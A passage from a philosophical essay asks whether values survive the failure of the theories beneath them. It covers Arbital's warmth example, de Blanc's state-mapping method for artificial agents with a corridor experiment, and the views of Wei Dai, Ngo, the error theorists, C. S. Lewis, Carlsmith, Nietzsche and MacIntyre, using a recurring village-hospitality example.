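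### Why consistency cannot settle the matter

Arbital compares three agents. The confused agent still has its old feelings about warmth, but it knows that heat is disordered motion and can't fit the two together. It wants to resolve this tension, and could do so by becoming either an eraser, which has removed every feeling about warmth as if it had never had any, or a keeper, which feels about disordered motion what people used to feel about warmth.

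The eraser doesn't value warmth and doesn't want to, while the keeper values the motion of particles and is content to do so. Both are consistent, and neither has any reason, by its own standards, to become the other. A desire for consistency can therefore give the confused agent a reason to resolve its confusion, but not a reason to become one rather than the other. In the same way, the contract village could be consistent without hospitality.

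Arbital appeals instead to the intuitions the confused agent has before it adopts any theory. To someone who still loves things, becoming an agent for which nothing has value doesn't seem very sensible. This wouldn't persuade the eraser, but arguments for erasing don't persuade the keeper either, so the eraser's indifference gives the confused agent no reason to follow it. Arbital adds that humans are perhaps lucky that they can't rewrite their own emotions, because a person who comes to see erasing as the ideal still has the old feelings and can be talked out of it.

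### Is the appeal circular?

An argument is circular if nobody could accept its premises without already accepting its conclusion. The argument about warmth starts from the premise that people still love warmth and would hate to end up loving nothing, and concludes that they should care about the motion of particles. It is not circular, because a confused person can accept the premise without ever having heard of rescuing a value. Reflective equilibrium also starts from judgements like this premise.

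Arbital holds that people *should* carry their values over, but "should" is itself one of the notions it tries to rescue. Many people feel that rightness is a basic property of the world that would move any intelligent being that knew of it, and there may be no such property. People use their rough sense of "should" to decide to keep the notion, and the tidier notion they end up with endorses that decision. Arbital grants that one could call this circular, but says that one could equally call it self-consistent.

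By Arbital's own reasoning, this is a weak defence. The eraser's outlook is self-consistent too, since somebody who had given up on "should" altogether would later find nothing wrong with having done so. If self-consistency can't decide between the eraser and the keeper beforehand, it can't vindicate the keeper afterwards, so the argument depends entirely on the starting intuition. Some confused people will also feel an opposing intuition, such as a dislike of clinging to comforting ideas, and the argument offers little to anyone who feels that more strongly.

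The intuition is also narrower than the conclusion. Hardly anyone wants to be an agent to whom nothing matters, but a person who stopped valuing warmth would still care about friendship, music and good food. The fear of having no values left is therefore a weak reason to keep one value out of ten. A defender of Arbital's view could reply that friendship and music consist of moving particles too, so anyone who drops warmth for that reason ought to drop everything else. This reply works for things that turn out to have parts, but not for a single value that has lost its object, because someone can drop that value and keep the rest.

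### Rewinding past a mistake

Before physicists understood heat as motion, many of them thought it was an invisible fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Suppose people who love warmth had accepted this theory and decided that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could stop valuing warmth. They could also start valuing whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, but that would be odd, because what they loved was things like warm summers.

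Arbital suggests that they instead go back to their liking for warmth, which came before their false theory about caloric. They can discard the theory as a mistake and carry the liking over to the motion of particles.

A more serious example is divine command theory, according to which an act is good because God wants it. Someone who holds this theory and then loses their faith can respond in three ways, all of them consistent. They can lament that nothing is good any more. They can look for the nearest thing to a god and obey that. Or they can go back to the feelings they had about cruelty and kindness before they explained them by God's will, and work out what those feelings respond to in a world without God. According to Arbital, a confused person would probably prefer the third response to the second, because their original feelings would need much less adjustment to fit a world without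 God than the theory would need to fit a substitute god.

Something similar could happen in the village. Suppose a preacher had once convinced the villagers that the mountain's patron saint sends every traveller, and that this is why they must not turn travellers away. Villagers who stop believing in the saint might bolt their doors. But they pitied people like the pedlar in the snow before the preacher arrived, and they can go back to that pity. This would be harder for their grandchildren if the grandchildren had learnt to care about travellers only as the saint's messengers. People who rewind must also decide which of their other moral theories to keep.

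People can't return to what they valued before a mistake if the mistake is inborn. Arbital describes hypothetical aliens who instinctively feel that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are therefore right. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They could decide that a queen's commands are valid if she knows a lot, or they could try to build a queen who knows as much as possible.

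Arbital also suggests testing whether a rescue is good by asking what you would value if you had always known the truth and nobody had suggested that you should be upset about it. A child who knew from the start that heat is motion would probably love warm summers anyway. The test also separates rewinding from looking for a substitute, since a child who had never heard of caloric would hardly grow up to prize electricity in its place. The result is less comfortable for values that only the mistaken belief produced. A child who had never heard of the saint might pity travellers without feeling her grandmother's reverence, and the test then implies that the reverence can go.

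### Matching one model of the world to another

Arbital says that people should carry values over but gives no procedure for cases more complicated than the heat example. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a procedure for simple artificial agents. The agent starts with a model of its environment and a utility function defined on that model's states. It then comes to believe a new model with different states, for which its utility function is undefined.

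In both models, the environment is always in one of a finite number of states, which the agent can't see directly. At each step, the agent acts, the environment moves to another state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The two models have the same possible actions and readings, since these depend on the agent's body.

De Blanc proposes finding a map, φ, that matches every new state to one or more old states, with probabilities that add up to 1. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it matches, weighted by those probabilities. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. The names of the states should make no difference, and if the models have nearly the same structure, the maps should match their states nearly one to one.

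To find good maps, the agent tests whether each model can stand in for the other. It starts from a new state, translates it into the old model with φ, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back with ψ. The answer should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The agent runs the same test in the other direction, and also checks that matched states produce the same sensor readings. It then chooses the two maps that make the total disagreement as small as possible:

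Σ D(T₁, ψT₀φ) + Σ D(T₀, φT₁ψ) + D(A₁, A₀φ) + D(A₀, A₁ψ)

T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' predictions of what an action leads to, and A₀ and A₁ are their predictions of sensor readings. The sums run over all actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If a model assigns a result probability 1 and the translated prediction assigns it probability q, the penalty is −ln q, which is 0 when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0.

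De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into an end wall. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search that started from random maps reached different solutions in different runs, and the matches below come from the best of ten. The last column is an added example that applies the same map to an agent whose goal had been to stand on the second square.

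| New square | Old square it matches | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

The agent therefore still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions an alternative in which the agent stops one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought. This is less plausible, since only the last square produces the sensor reading for the right end.

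The match in the middle of the corridor is much looser. Suppose the agent steps right from new square 2 to new square 3. In the old model, this translates to a step from old square 2 to old square 3. But ψ translates old square 3 as new square 4 with probability 0.715 and as new square 3 with probability 0.283, so the penalty is −ln 0.283, or about 1.26. The penalty for the same step at the right-hand wall is 0.

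De Blanc observes that an agent can translate a state into the other model and back and nearly recover the original. This holds for the two ends, but the middle square of the longer corridor comes back as itself only about 28% of the time. That doesn't matter to an agent that wants to reach the end, but an agent that wanted to stand on the second square would now also half-value the third.

De Blanc's method is also a poor guide when the valued object never existed. If the old model gives a result some probability and the translation gives it none, the penalty is infinite, so the agent has to find at least a partial match for every state reachable in the old model. If the old model had included a door to paradise at the end of the corridor, the agent would have to match paradise to something in the new corridor, even though nothing there resembled it. In Arbital's terms, it would be looking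 for the nearest thing to caloric. The method does not let the agent conclude that part of its old model was a mistake and go back to a point before that mistake.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says that it takes too much computation for large models, and hopes only to open the subject. Constantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, also thinks that much work remains on when a model's answers should survive changes to the model. The corridor is also an easy case. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, complains that writers on the subject usually choose examples in which it is fairly obvious what people would want. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Filan (2022), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong says that if someone paints a car a slightly different colour, there is only one sensible way to extend the concept of a car to it, but that after an extreme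 change of ontology it may be quite unclear what to do.

### How people avoid the translation

De Blanc suggested finding out how human beings solve the problem. In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai answers that they mostly don't solve it. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas and pets, and its goals refer to them. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, receives none, and crashes.

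People have learnt particle physics and can still act on their values. Wei Dai thinks this is because they keep those values and their everyday ontology of themselves, other people and mere matter, and add some rules of thumb for using physics in special situations. For example, a doctor can use chemistry to choose a painkiller without deciding which movements of particles are pain.

Wei Dai calls this rather clever but doubts that it would work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. One reader saw no sign of a crisis and asked for examples of serious moral problems today. Another gave the example of deciding when a fetus or baby becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and which animals can feel such pain. Everyday ontology treats pain almost as a label attached to a person, so it helps little when it is unclear whether a creature counts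 as a person.

A different reader argued that everyday values already refer to the real world. Particles produce our perception of a coin, and the perception leads to a judgement of value, so one can treat the two steps as a single process from particles to value. De Blanc's method has the same form, since it goes from a new state to an old one and then to a utility. But this works only if there is something to perceive. Another reader pointed out that a thing that isn't real seems far harder to deal with than one that is real but not fundamental.

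Wei Dai suggests that no translation may be principled enough to satisfy the many people who dislike moral arbitrariness, because evolution put our picture of the world together piecemeal. In that case, he thinks, feelings of nihilism could be legitimate. A reader replied that the problem is too many translations rather than none. Both could be right. If many translations fit the old judgements equally well, people who can't accept an arbitrary choice will reject them all, while others will pick one.

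LessWrong's short entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear human example. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild case at most, because someone who stops believing in God still believes in themselves, other people and matter. But a small change in ontology can greatly change a person's values. One reader described a believer who ranks God's displeasure above every other evil. Almost any action has some slight chance of displeasing God, so the other evils hardly ever affect what the believer does. After losing faith, the believer has only those other evils to decide by.

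### Which values survive better theories

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo asks what would happen to people's values if they kept improving their ontologies and restated their values in each new one. The possible outcomes range from an extreme where people with very different values end up with similar ones to an extreme where people with almost identical values end up far apart. Ngo proposes to treat moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, as a matter of how close we are to the extreme where values converge.

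In one of his examples, an egoist cares only about his own pleasure and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Both come to accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so no single person is the egoist's future self. The utilitarian has little to change, but a reasonable egoist will begin to care somewhat about people who are partly him, which moves him closer to the utilitarian.

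In his other example, two people who start with the same value come to disagree. Both make sacrifices to avoid coercing others. They then come to think of a mind as a group of parts that want different things, such as a career, good relationships or moral purity. One of them still objects only to coercion between people, and keeps forcing herself to do her duty. The other decides that using guilt to bully the rest of one's mind is coercion too, and lets her moral side push her around less. Ngo sees no uniquely reasonable answer to which of them is right.

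The second case is a problem for anyone who hopes reinterpretation will lead a society to a single improved morality, because two villages could redefine hospitality with equal care and end up disagreeing about whom to admit. Discarding the value wouldn't guarantee agreement either, since the villages would still have to choose what to value next.

Ngo's question also depends on what counts as a reasonable restatement. He rules out pretending to have the old ontology and acting on the old values. This is uncomfortably close to what Wei Dai thinks people do, though people who speak of pain and coins usually know that these consist of something else, so they needn't pretend. To decide what is reasonable, Ngo would also restate our standards of rationality in the new ontology and balance the old standards against the new ones. Arbital's defence of "should" involves the same loop, but Ngo leaves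 open whether the loop settles down. If different ideas of rationality converge, we can define "reasonable" by what they converge on, but he concedes that anything goes if they strongly diverge. He guesses that we will learn much more about what it means to be rational but never have a complete account of it.

### What error theorists do with moral talk

Some philosophers think morality as a whole has no object. According to moral error theory, which J. L. Mackie defended in 1977, all moral judgements are false. Jaquet (2020) gives the usual reason in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*. A judgement such as "murder is wrong" presupposes a fact that would give everyone a reason not to murder, whatever they want, and error theorists deny that such facts exist.

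Error theorists have to decide what to do with their moral beliefs. In *The ‘Now What’ Problem for Error Theory*, Matt Lutz describes Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. His friend Rachel, watching a news report about a serial killer, asks him whether it isn't awful. An error theorist can't ask what Errol morally ought to say, but can still ask what would serve Errol's own aims, such as having true beliefs and keeping his friends.

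| Policy | What Errol thinks about the murders | How he can answer Rachel |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish moral talk | He hates them but doesn't think they were wrong | He says that he hates serial killers, without agreeing that the murders were awful |
| Keep it as a fiction | He plays along with the idea that they were wrong | He agrees, much as one might agree that Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street |
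| Keep believing it | He believes they were wrong, except when he does philosophy | He agrees and means it |
| Give it a new meaning | He thinks that he disapproves of them, or that they caused great suffering | He agrees, but means something new by "awful" |

Abolitionists such as Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner would give up moral talk, just as chemists stopped talking about phlogiston. Chemists had thought burning things gave off this substance, until they learnt that it didn't exist. Lutz doubts that people can do the same with morality, which they have absorbed since early childhood and which may even be innate. Errol's evasive answer would also be awkward, and if he told Rachel that the killer had done nothing wrong, he might lose her as a friend. A more serious problem is that moral beliefs restrain people. Without them, Errol has to work out his long-term interests correctly every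 time, and could talk himself into something he would otherwise find repulsive.

Jonas Olson recommends that error theorists keep their moral beliefs in everyday life and attend to error theory only in places like the seminar room. This would let Errol keep his friendship and his habits. But he would believe both that the murders were wrong and that nothing is wrong, which Lutz considers plainly irrational and perhaps impossible. Olson compares this to finding yourself believing a brilliant speech by a politician you know is a liar. Lutz replies that you have changed your mind and may change it back when the speech is over. If Errol's moral beliefs come and go in this way, he avoids the contradiction, but he holds those beliefs only in some settings.

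Philosophers disagree about whether Mackie held such a view. Mackie wrote that someone could keep their moral opinions while believing that those opinions were only attitudes and policies about conduct. Richard Joyce, another error theorist, reads this as advice to keep one's moral beliefs. Lutz points out that Mackie may instead have meant that people should give up the beliefs and live by the attitudes.

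Joyce himself proposes treating morality as a fiction. Errol would go along with moral claims in daily life, as a fan on a tour of London goes along with the story of Sherlock Holmes, but would reject them whenever he thought critically about them, and so would avoid false beliefs. The main drawback is that a fiction may be too weak to restrain him, since people seldom make real sacrifices for a story they know to be untrue. Lutz adds that it is irrational to act as though a claim were true without believing it. Jaquet reports the objection that two people who have adopted different moral fictions don't really disagree, any more than the readers of two different novels do.

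The last option is to keep the moral words and change what they mean. Toby Svoboda would have Errol use "wrong" to express disapproval, without stating any belief. Other philosophers would have him use it to state an ordinary fact, such as that the act causes great distress. Lutz, one of them, suggests facts about the speaker's own attitudes, so that "murder is wrong" would mean "I disapprove of murder". On Lutz's version, if Jim says that something is wrong and Pam says that it is right, both statements can be true, because each only reports an attitude. Supporters answer that Jim and Pam still disagree in the way that two people do when one wants a war to end and the other wants it to continue. Svoboda's version makes moral reasoning harder to explain. People argue that if stealing is wrong, then selling stolen goods is wrong too, but someone who says "if stealing is wrong" isn't expressing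 disapproval of anything. Errol also risks misleading Rachel, who will assume that he means what she means.

Jaquet argues that giving moral words a new meaning is another way of abolishing morality. Suppose a reformer keeps the word "wrong" but uses it to mean "causes great distress", while an abolitionist invents the word "rong" with the same meaning. They have the same beliefs and motives and only spell the word differently. Abolitionists don't object to people disliking murder or noticing the suffering it causes, and Garner even recommends replacing morality with other sources of motivation. So if the reformer can reason, disagree and restrain himself, the abolitionist can too. Lutz had tried to keep the two positions distinct by applying the name "abolitionist" only to people who discard every norm that others hold mainly on moral grounds, but Jaquet's abolitionists can still care about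 what those norms protect.

His argument relies on the premise that moral judgements can't survive without the presupposition that error theorists reject. Some concepts have survived such a loss. Physicists gave up absolute motion, but we still say that trains move. The concept of phlogiston didn't survive, because it was too closely tied to a false theory. Error theorists like Joyce think that morality resembles phlogiston in this respect, because a judgement that gave people reasons only if they had the right desires wouldn't strike us as a moral judgement at all. Arbital argues instead that a hunter-gatherer who has never discussed the nature of morality can feel that an act is wrong without any commitment to a basic property of wrongness, and that someone who grew up with a more modest account wouldn't find it disappointing.

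Brendan Cline makes a similar point against Joyce in *The tale of a moderate normative skeptic*. He argues that because Joyce accepts that people have some reasons to act, something very close to morality can be built from those reasons, which favours revising moral concepts over declaring them all empty. Joyce himself suggests in *Metaethical pluralism* that moral naturalism, which places moral properties within the natural world, and moral scepticism may both be permissible positions. The choice between them is much like the one between the keeper and the eraser, except that a naturalist and a sceptic need not differ in what they care about.

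Because of this difference, a person can give up moral talk without discarding a value. If Errol stops calling murder wrong but still cares, for its own sake, that nobody suffers as the victims did, he has given up a theory about his value and kept the value. But he can no longer claim that the killer, who may not care about the victims at all, had a reason to spare them.

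## Can a new morality be justified without drawing on the old one?

A villager who wants to replace hospitality with contracts has to say why contracts are better. She could say that they are fairer or would house more people, but then she relies on fairness and concern for the homeless, which her neighbours already value. In *The Abolition of Man*, the literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1944) argued that no moral innovator can justify a new value without borrowing from inherited morality, and that anyone who accepts part of that morality has no ground for rejecting the rest. He makes a good case that innovators must borrow, but a much weaker one that they may not choose which parts to keep.

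### Why facts and instincts are not enough

Lewis began with a school English textbook by two writers to whom he gave the pseudonyms Gaius and Titius. They told pupils that someone who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Yet they approved of peace, cleanliness and democratic life without any such doubts, and expected their pupils to do the same. Lewis thought that people who debunk traditional values usually hold others that they never examine.

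He then imagined an Innovator who strips away sentiment and looks for a rational basis for values. Lewis tested him on a hard case, that of people who die so that others may live. The argument has five steps:

1. Facts alone don't tell anyone what to do. "This will preserve society" is a reason to act only for someone who also accepts that society ought to be preserved.
2. Instinct doesn't supply the missing premise, because having an impulse doesn't show that one ought to obey it.
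3. The Innovator's values must therefore come from somewhere else, and the only other source is the morality he inherited.
4. That morality includes other values with the same authority as the ones he keeps.
5. So he must accept all of it or none of it.

The step about instinct needs the most defence. If people couldn't help obeying an instinct to preserve the species, nobody would need to write books urging them to obey it. The Innovator also can't promise that obeying it will make them happy, since in this case it will kill them. He has to say that they ought to obey it, which is itself a value judgement. Instincts also conflict, so he needs a standard for choosing between them. Lewis doubted that most people have an instinct to care about posterity. He thought they have an impulse to protect their children and grandchildren, which weakens the further ahead they look.

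Lewis called inherited morality the Tao, Chinese for "the Way." He thought Plato, Aristotle, the Stoics, Christianity, Hinduism and Confucianism shared its central belief, that some attitudes truly fit the world and others don't. He found all the Innovator's principles in the Tao. Confucius taught that a gentleman has brothers everywhere within the four seas, and Locke wrote that humanity is to be preserved. Lewis compared such principles to axioms, which people reason from but can't reach as conclusions.

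But the Tao contains duties to parents and ancestors as well as to descendants. It requires people to be just and keep faith as well as to feed the hungry. A nationalist can find in it a duty to his own kin, but also the rule that all men are brothers. Lewis asked what right the Innovator had to keep one duty in each pair and drop the other, and could see no answer. He did allow one consistent alternative, which is to give up values altogether and do whatever one likes. His argument here is therefore aimed at people who want new values, and he addressed those who want none in a later lecture.

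### What makes a change an advance

Lewis admitted that inherited morality contained contradictions and some absurdities, and that it needed criticism and even development. But he wanted the changes to come from people who had absorbed its spirit. He compared them to a poet who loves his language and may alter it greatly, unlike a theorist who treats it as a mere tool and wants to simplify its spelling for the sake of commerce. In his view, a legitimate reformer can argue that a precept conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental, or that it fails to express the value it is meant to express. The villagers who opened their doors to refugees made the second argument when they said that a custom for travellers missed the point of hospitality.

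His example of a real advance is the Golden Rule. Confucius taught people not to do to others what they would not like done to themselves, and Jesus taught them to do as they would be done by. The negative rule forbids me to push you into a river, while the positive one also tells me to pull you out. Lewis calls the step an advance because of how it looks to people on either side of it:

- Nobody who rejected the old maxim could see a reason to accept the new one.
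- Anyone who accepted the old maxim would at once recognise the new one as an extension of the same principle.
- If they still rejected it, they would say that it went too far, and not that it was foreign to everything they valued.

Lewis considers Nietzsche's morality, by contrast, a mere innovation. He argues that we can accept it only if we scrap traditional morality as an error, which leaves us no ground for any value judgement. He compares an advance to advising people who enjoy fresh vegetables to grow their own, and an innovation to advising them to throw away their bread and eat bricks.

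Lewis's 1944 printing lacks this passage and attributes the positive rule to Confucius as well as Jesus. His account of a moral advance doesn't depend on who taught which rule, but it has another weakness. Suppose the villagers believe that a man must avenge his murdered brother, and somebody proposes extending the duty to cousins. Only people who accept the old duty would see a reason for the new one. They would recognise the principle as the same, and those who disliked the proposal would say it went too far. The proposal meets all of Lewis's conditions for an advance, even though it would cause more feuds.

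A change that meets Lewis's conditions therefore continues an old principle, roughly as an extension does, but it isn't necessarily an improvement. The principle itself also has to be sound, and for that Lewis relies on his belief that the Tao is objectively valid.

### From borrowing some to accepting all

Lewis's last step works against innovators who reject some values merely because nobody can prove them from the facts. By that standard, they must reject all values. Someone who dismisses the duty to parents as superstition for this reason must also dismiss the duty to posterity, since nobody can prove that either.

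But people can have other reasons for rejecting a value, and Lewis himself mentions two of them. To remove a contradiction from the Tao, a reformer has to keep one precept and drop or amend another. She can't justify her choice by saying that the precept she keeps belongs to the tradition, because both do. She has to say that it is more fundamental, that she is surer of it, or that it fits better with people's other beliefs. Once Lewis allows his reformer to argue this way, he has to allow the Innovator to do the same. Someone who keeps the duty to feed the hungry but weakens the duty to ancestors may well think that the latter conflicts with something more fundamental.

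Lewis's comparison of values with axioms also counts against him. Mathematicians can't prove the axioms of a geometry within it, but they can replace one and keep the rest. In the nineteenth century, they did this with Euclid's postulate about parallel lines and obtained new geometries that were as consistent as his. Values that share an origin can also be rejected separately. Similarly, a villager may have learnt from her grandmother that willow bark eases pain and that toads cure warts, and she can stop believing in the toads but still trust the bark. Lewis could answer that remedies, unlike values, can fail in use, but reflective equilibrium is a way of testing values too.

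Lewis sometimes claims only that we must accept the "ultimate platitudes" of practical reason as absolutely valid. This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it doesn't rule out much. The Innovator can agree and then argue about which duties are ultimate. Lewis concedes that it may be hard to decide where legitimate criticism ends and the fatal kind begins.

The surviving claim is that nobody can justify a value after setting aside every other value at once. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Eventually they might replace every plank. In the same way, a society could in principle justify each change by the values it held at the time and end up with none of those it started with. Lewis's argument applies to each change separately and doesn't rule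 out this result.

### Values without a warrant from outside

In an essay on whether people may shape the values of future generations and of AI systems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the least controversial reading of Lewis is that moral argument must give our moral intuitions some provisional authority. But at times Lewis seems to want all of traditional morality to have absolute authority, and to let only those who have grasped its spirit change it. The argument about facts and instinct supports only the weaker claim.

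Lewis supports the stronger claim with a warning. He imagines a generation of Conditioners who can give all their descendants whatever values they choose. They no longer believe in the Tao, so they have only their own impulses to guide them. Lewis concludes that without a belief in objective value, all rule is tyranny. Carlsmith replies that even if this were true, it wouldn't show that objective values exist. The bad consequences of their absence would only give us reason to hope that they exist. A ruler who wrongly believed that objective values supported him might also find it harder to notice his own tyranny.

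Carlsmith also denies that people without the Tao would have nothing to guide them. Naturalists, who think that humans and their values are wholly part of nature, can be vegetarians, tree-huggers or art critics. Lewis objected that once the Conditioners ask whether to preserve people's sense of duty, they can't use duty to decide. Carlsmith thinks that we can and must use our values to judge those same values. If someone asked us whether to make ourselves love cruelty and rocks in place of joy and beauty, we could refuse because we love joy and beauty and don't want a world without them. That answer comes from our present values, and we are confused only if we imagine that something beyond us has confirmed it.

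Jordan (2008) reaches a similar conclusion from psychology in *The Invention of Man*. Lewis thought that a person who stands outside all judgements of value could choose among impulses only by their strength. Jordan replies that the strength of an impulse already depends on the person's existing motivations, so nobody chooses from outside them. He argues that a man who could remove his liking for chocolate will choose more wisely if he knows why he has it, what part it has played in his life and what would change if he lost it. This is plausible, but the knowledge helps him only because he also cares about other things, such as his health or his friends' opinion.

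In both replies, naturalists agree with Lewis that innovators must borrow from old values, since people can judge new values only by the ones they already have. They disagree with him about authority, because they treat every inherited value as open to revision in light of the others. As a result, if someone who already loved cruelty defended it the way Carlsmith defends joy, a naturalist could oppose him but couldn't point to a standard that binds him whatever he wants. Lewis believes he can point to one, but it would hardly help him persuade the man, because on his own account people with a corrupt upbringing can't see the starting point of ethics.

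Carlsmith admits another difficulty for anyone who wants to teach a new morality. Lewis contrasts a Roman father who believes it is sweet to die for one's country, and teaches his son so, with modern educators who might teach the same thing only because sons who believe it are useful. If there are no objective values, even the sincere father seems to be shaping the boy to suit himself. With adults, a teacher can try to do no more than show them what follows from values they already hold. But a small child has few settled values to respect, and somebody has to influence the child.

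Carlsmith thinks that ordinary norms still separate argument from conditioning. It matters whether people consent to being influenced, understand what is happening and are free to leave, and whether the influence comes through a thought experiment or direct changes to the brain. These norms protect the adults of the contract village, who can weigh the case for contracts and reject it. They protect the next generation less, because those children will grow up with contracts much as their parents grew up with hospitality.

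### Nietzsche's standard

Friedrich Nietzsche's books describe a partial break with traditional morality, although Lewis presents him as breaking with it completely. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche argues that ancient nobles called themselves good because they were powerful, proud and truthful, and called common people bad. In his account, the weak resented the nobles and created a rival morality in which the powerful were evil and the meek were good. He holds that Christianity spread this morality across Europe, and that this morality survives among people who have stopped believing in God. He calls for a revaluation of values, which begins by asking what our moral values are worth. He most wants people to discard their reverence for pity, self-denial and equality, and their habit of feeling guilty about their own strength.

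Nietzsche judges moral values by whether they have helped or hindered human flourishing, and whether they express an abundance of life or its decline. In *The Antichrist* (1888), he says more bluntly that good is whatever heightens power in human beings and bad is whatever comes from weakness. By this standard he condemns pity, which he thinks spreads suffering and preserves what is failing.

Nietzsche inherits much of this standard. He takes his admiration for strength and pride largely from the nobles, whose values he considers older than Christian ones. His insistence on truthfulness comes, by his own account, from Christianity. He argues in *The Gay Science* that Christianity trained people to examine their consciences so strictly that they eventually became too honest to believe in God. He applies this to himself in the preface he added to *Daybreak*, where he says that he withdraws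 his faith in morality out of morality. When he uses truthfulness against the rest of Christian ethics, he appeals to a precept that its defenders regard as fundamental, which is what Lewis allows a legitimate reformer to do.

Truthfulness alone doesn't justify Nietzsche's conclusion, however. An honest Christian might accept that resentment first led people to praise meekness and still think that meekness is good. Nietzsche saw this, and wrote in *The Gay Science* that even if a morality grew out of an error, that wouldn't settle its value. To condemn meekness he needs the standard of life and power, but he gives little reason to adopt it to a reader who cares more about protecting the weak than about producing great human beings. If he bases the standard on a drive for power in all living things, he faces Lewis's objection that having an impulse doesn't show that one ought to obey it. Scholars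 disagree about whether Nietzsche thought his standard had any authority over people who don't share it. If he didn't, he could accept the objection and address only people who share the standard.

In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Nietzsche mocks the novelist George Eliot and other English moralists for giving up the Christian God but keeping Christian morality. He considers Christianity a system that falls apart when people remove its central belief. Lewis's view is surprisingly similar. He insists that his case for traditional morality doesn't rest on God, but he also thinks that people can't keep part of that morality and reject the rest. The villagers who stopped believing in their patron saint and went back to pitying travellers are a counterexample to both. Nietzsche was more selective in *Daybreak*, where he keeps many of the old verdicts but discards the values that used to support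 them. He says that people should still avoid many of the acts they call immoral and do many that they call moral, but for different reasons.

### Crises in a tradition

Alasdair MacIntyre's *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977) offers a way to compare an old outlook with a new one without first agreeing on where authority comes from. MacIntyre begins with people whose understanding of their own lives suddenly fails. One man believes his colleagues value him highly, and then his employers fire him. Another learns that his supposed close friends voted to keep him out of their club. Both men lose more than one belief, because they can no longer trust how they interpreted other people's behaviour.

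*Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) explains that MacIntyre thinks such a crisis ends when the person finds a new account of what happened. The account must show both how he could sensibly have held his old beliefs and how they misled him so badly. MacIntyre applied the idea to science, against Thomas Kuhn's suggestion that rival scientific frameworks may be too different to compare. General relativity meets the requirement because it explains both why Newton's mechanics succeeded and why it was wrong about Mercury's orbit.

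In 1988 MacIntyre set out three requirements for a tradition to overcome a crisis. Both of the village's options can make some attempt to meet them.

| Requirement | Redefined hospitality | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem that caused the crisis | The village can tell which refugees have the strongest claims, though it may still run out of beds | The village can match guests to beds, but people who can't pay or find a guarantor stay outside |
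| Explain why the old outlook could fail | "Traveller" picked out people with no other recourse only while most people in need were passing through | An unlimited duty to lodge strangers was affordable only while few of them came |
| Fit the solution and the explanation into the tradition's larger story | The village has always protected people who depended on it | The village has always dealt fairly, and hospitality was an early form of exchange |

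MacIntyre's requirements therefore don't rule out discarding a value. The advocate of contracts can even claim to continue the village's traditions if she finds an older value that contracts would carry on. But the villagers can check her story by asking whether people too old to travel again still took in travelers. If they did, she has misdescribed the value she wants to replace, and the redefinition explains the old custom better.

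A more radical break is also possible. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith*, an article that applies these ideas to religion, points out that another tradition may have the resources to solve a crisis when one's own does not. People who then convert are moving towards a view that makes more sense of things, and their choice need not be irrational, even if they discard most of their old values. But they still don't judge from outside all traditions, which MacIntyre thinks is impossible. The problem came from their old outlook, and the new one has to explain why the old one couldn't solve it.

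The life of the novelist Vasily Grossman, one of MacIntyre's later examples, shows how sharp such a break can be. Grossman began as a compliant writer of Soviet fiction and became a witness against Soviet tyranny. According to Lutz, his commitment to truthfulness and justice changed him, so he rejected the system he had served on the basis of standards he still held.

MacIntyre's test is harder to apply in ethics than in science. A crisis starts only when people notice a failure, so a village content with its customs may have no crisis, however badly it treats its widows. Defenders of rival moralities can also explain each other's views too easily. Nietzsche explains Christian humility as resentment, and a Christian can explain Nietzsche's contempt for humility as pride. MacIntyre holds that such explanations must fit the real world, so one may be truer than the other, but ethics has no observation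 like that of Mercury's orbit to decide between them.

People can also mistake a decline for progress. In MacIntyre's history of Catholic philosophy, thinkers after Thomas Aquinas followed Duns Scotus and William of Ockham and damaged their tradition with changes they took to be improvements, though followers of Scotus would disagree. MacIntyre's contrast between two literary characters suggests how to live with this risk. Jane Austen's Emma discovers that she was wrong and moves straight to confidence in a new belief, while Hamlet learns from his crisis that his standards of judgement may fail him again. MacIntyre complains that philosophers have usually responded as Emma does.

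## When is a redefined value still the same value?

Anyone who calls a change in a value a reinterpretation has to show that the value survived, not only its name. Suppose an innkeeper persuades his neighbours that "hospitality" means giving paying guests good service. His definition is clearer than the old custom, but the neighbours could follow it and still leave a woman with no money to sleep outside. Philosophers who study how to improve concepts call a similar worry "changing the subject".

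### Carnap's exact concepts

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, thought that people should often replace a vague concept with a more exact one, and in 1950 he set out four criteria for doing it well. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, explains them with Carnap's own example, the replacement of "warmer" by "temperature":

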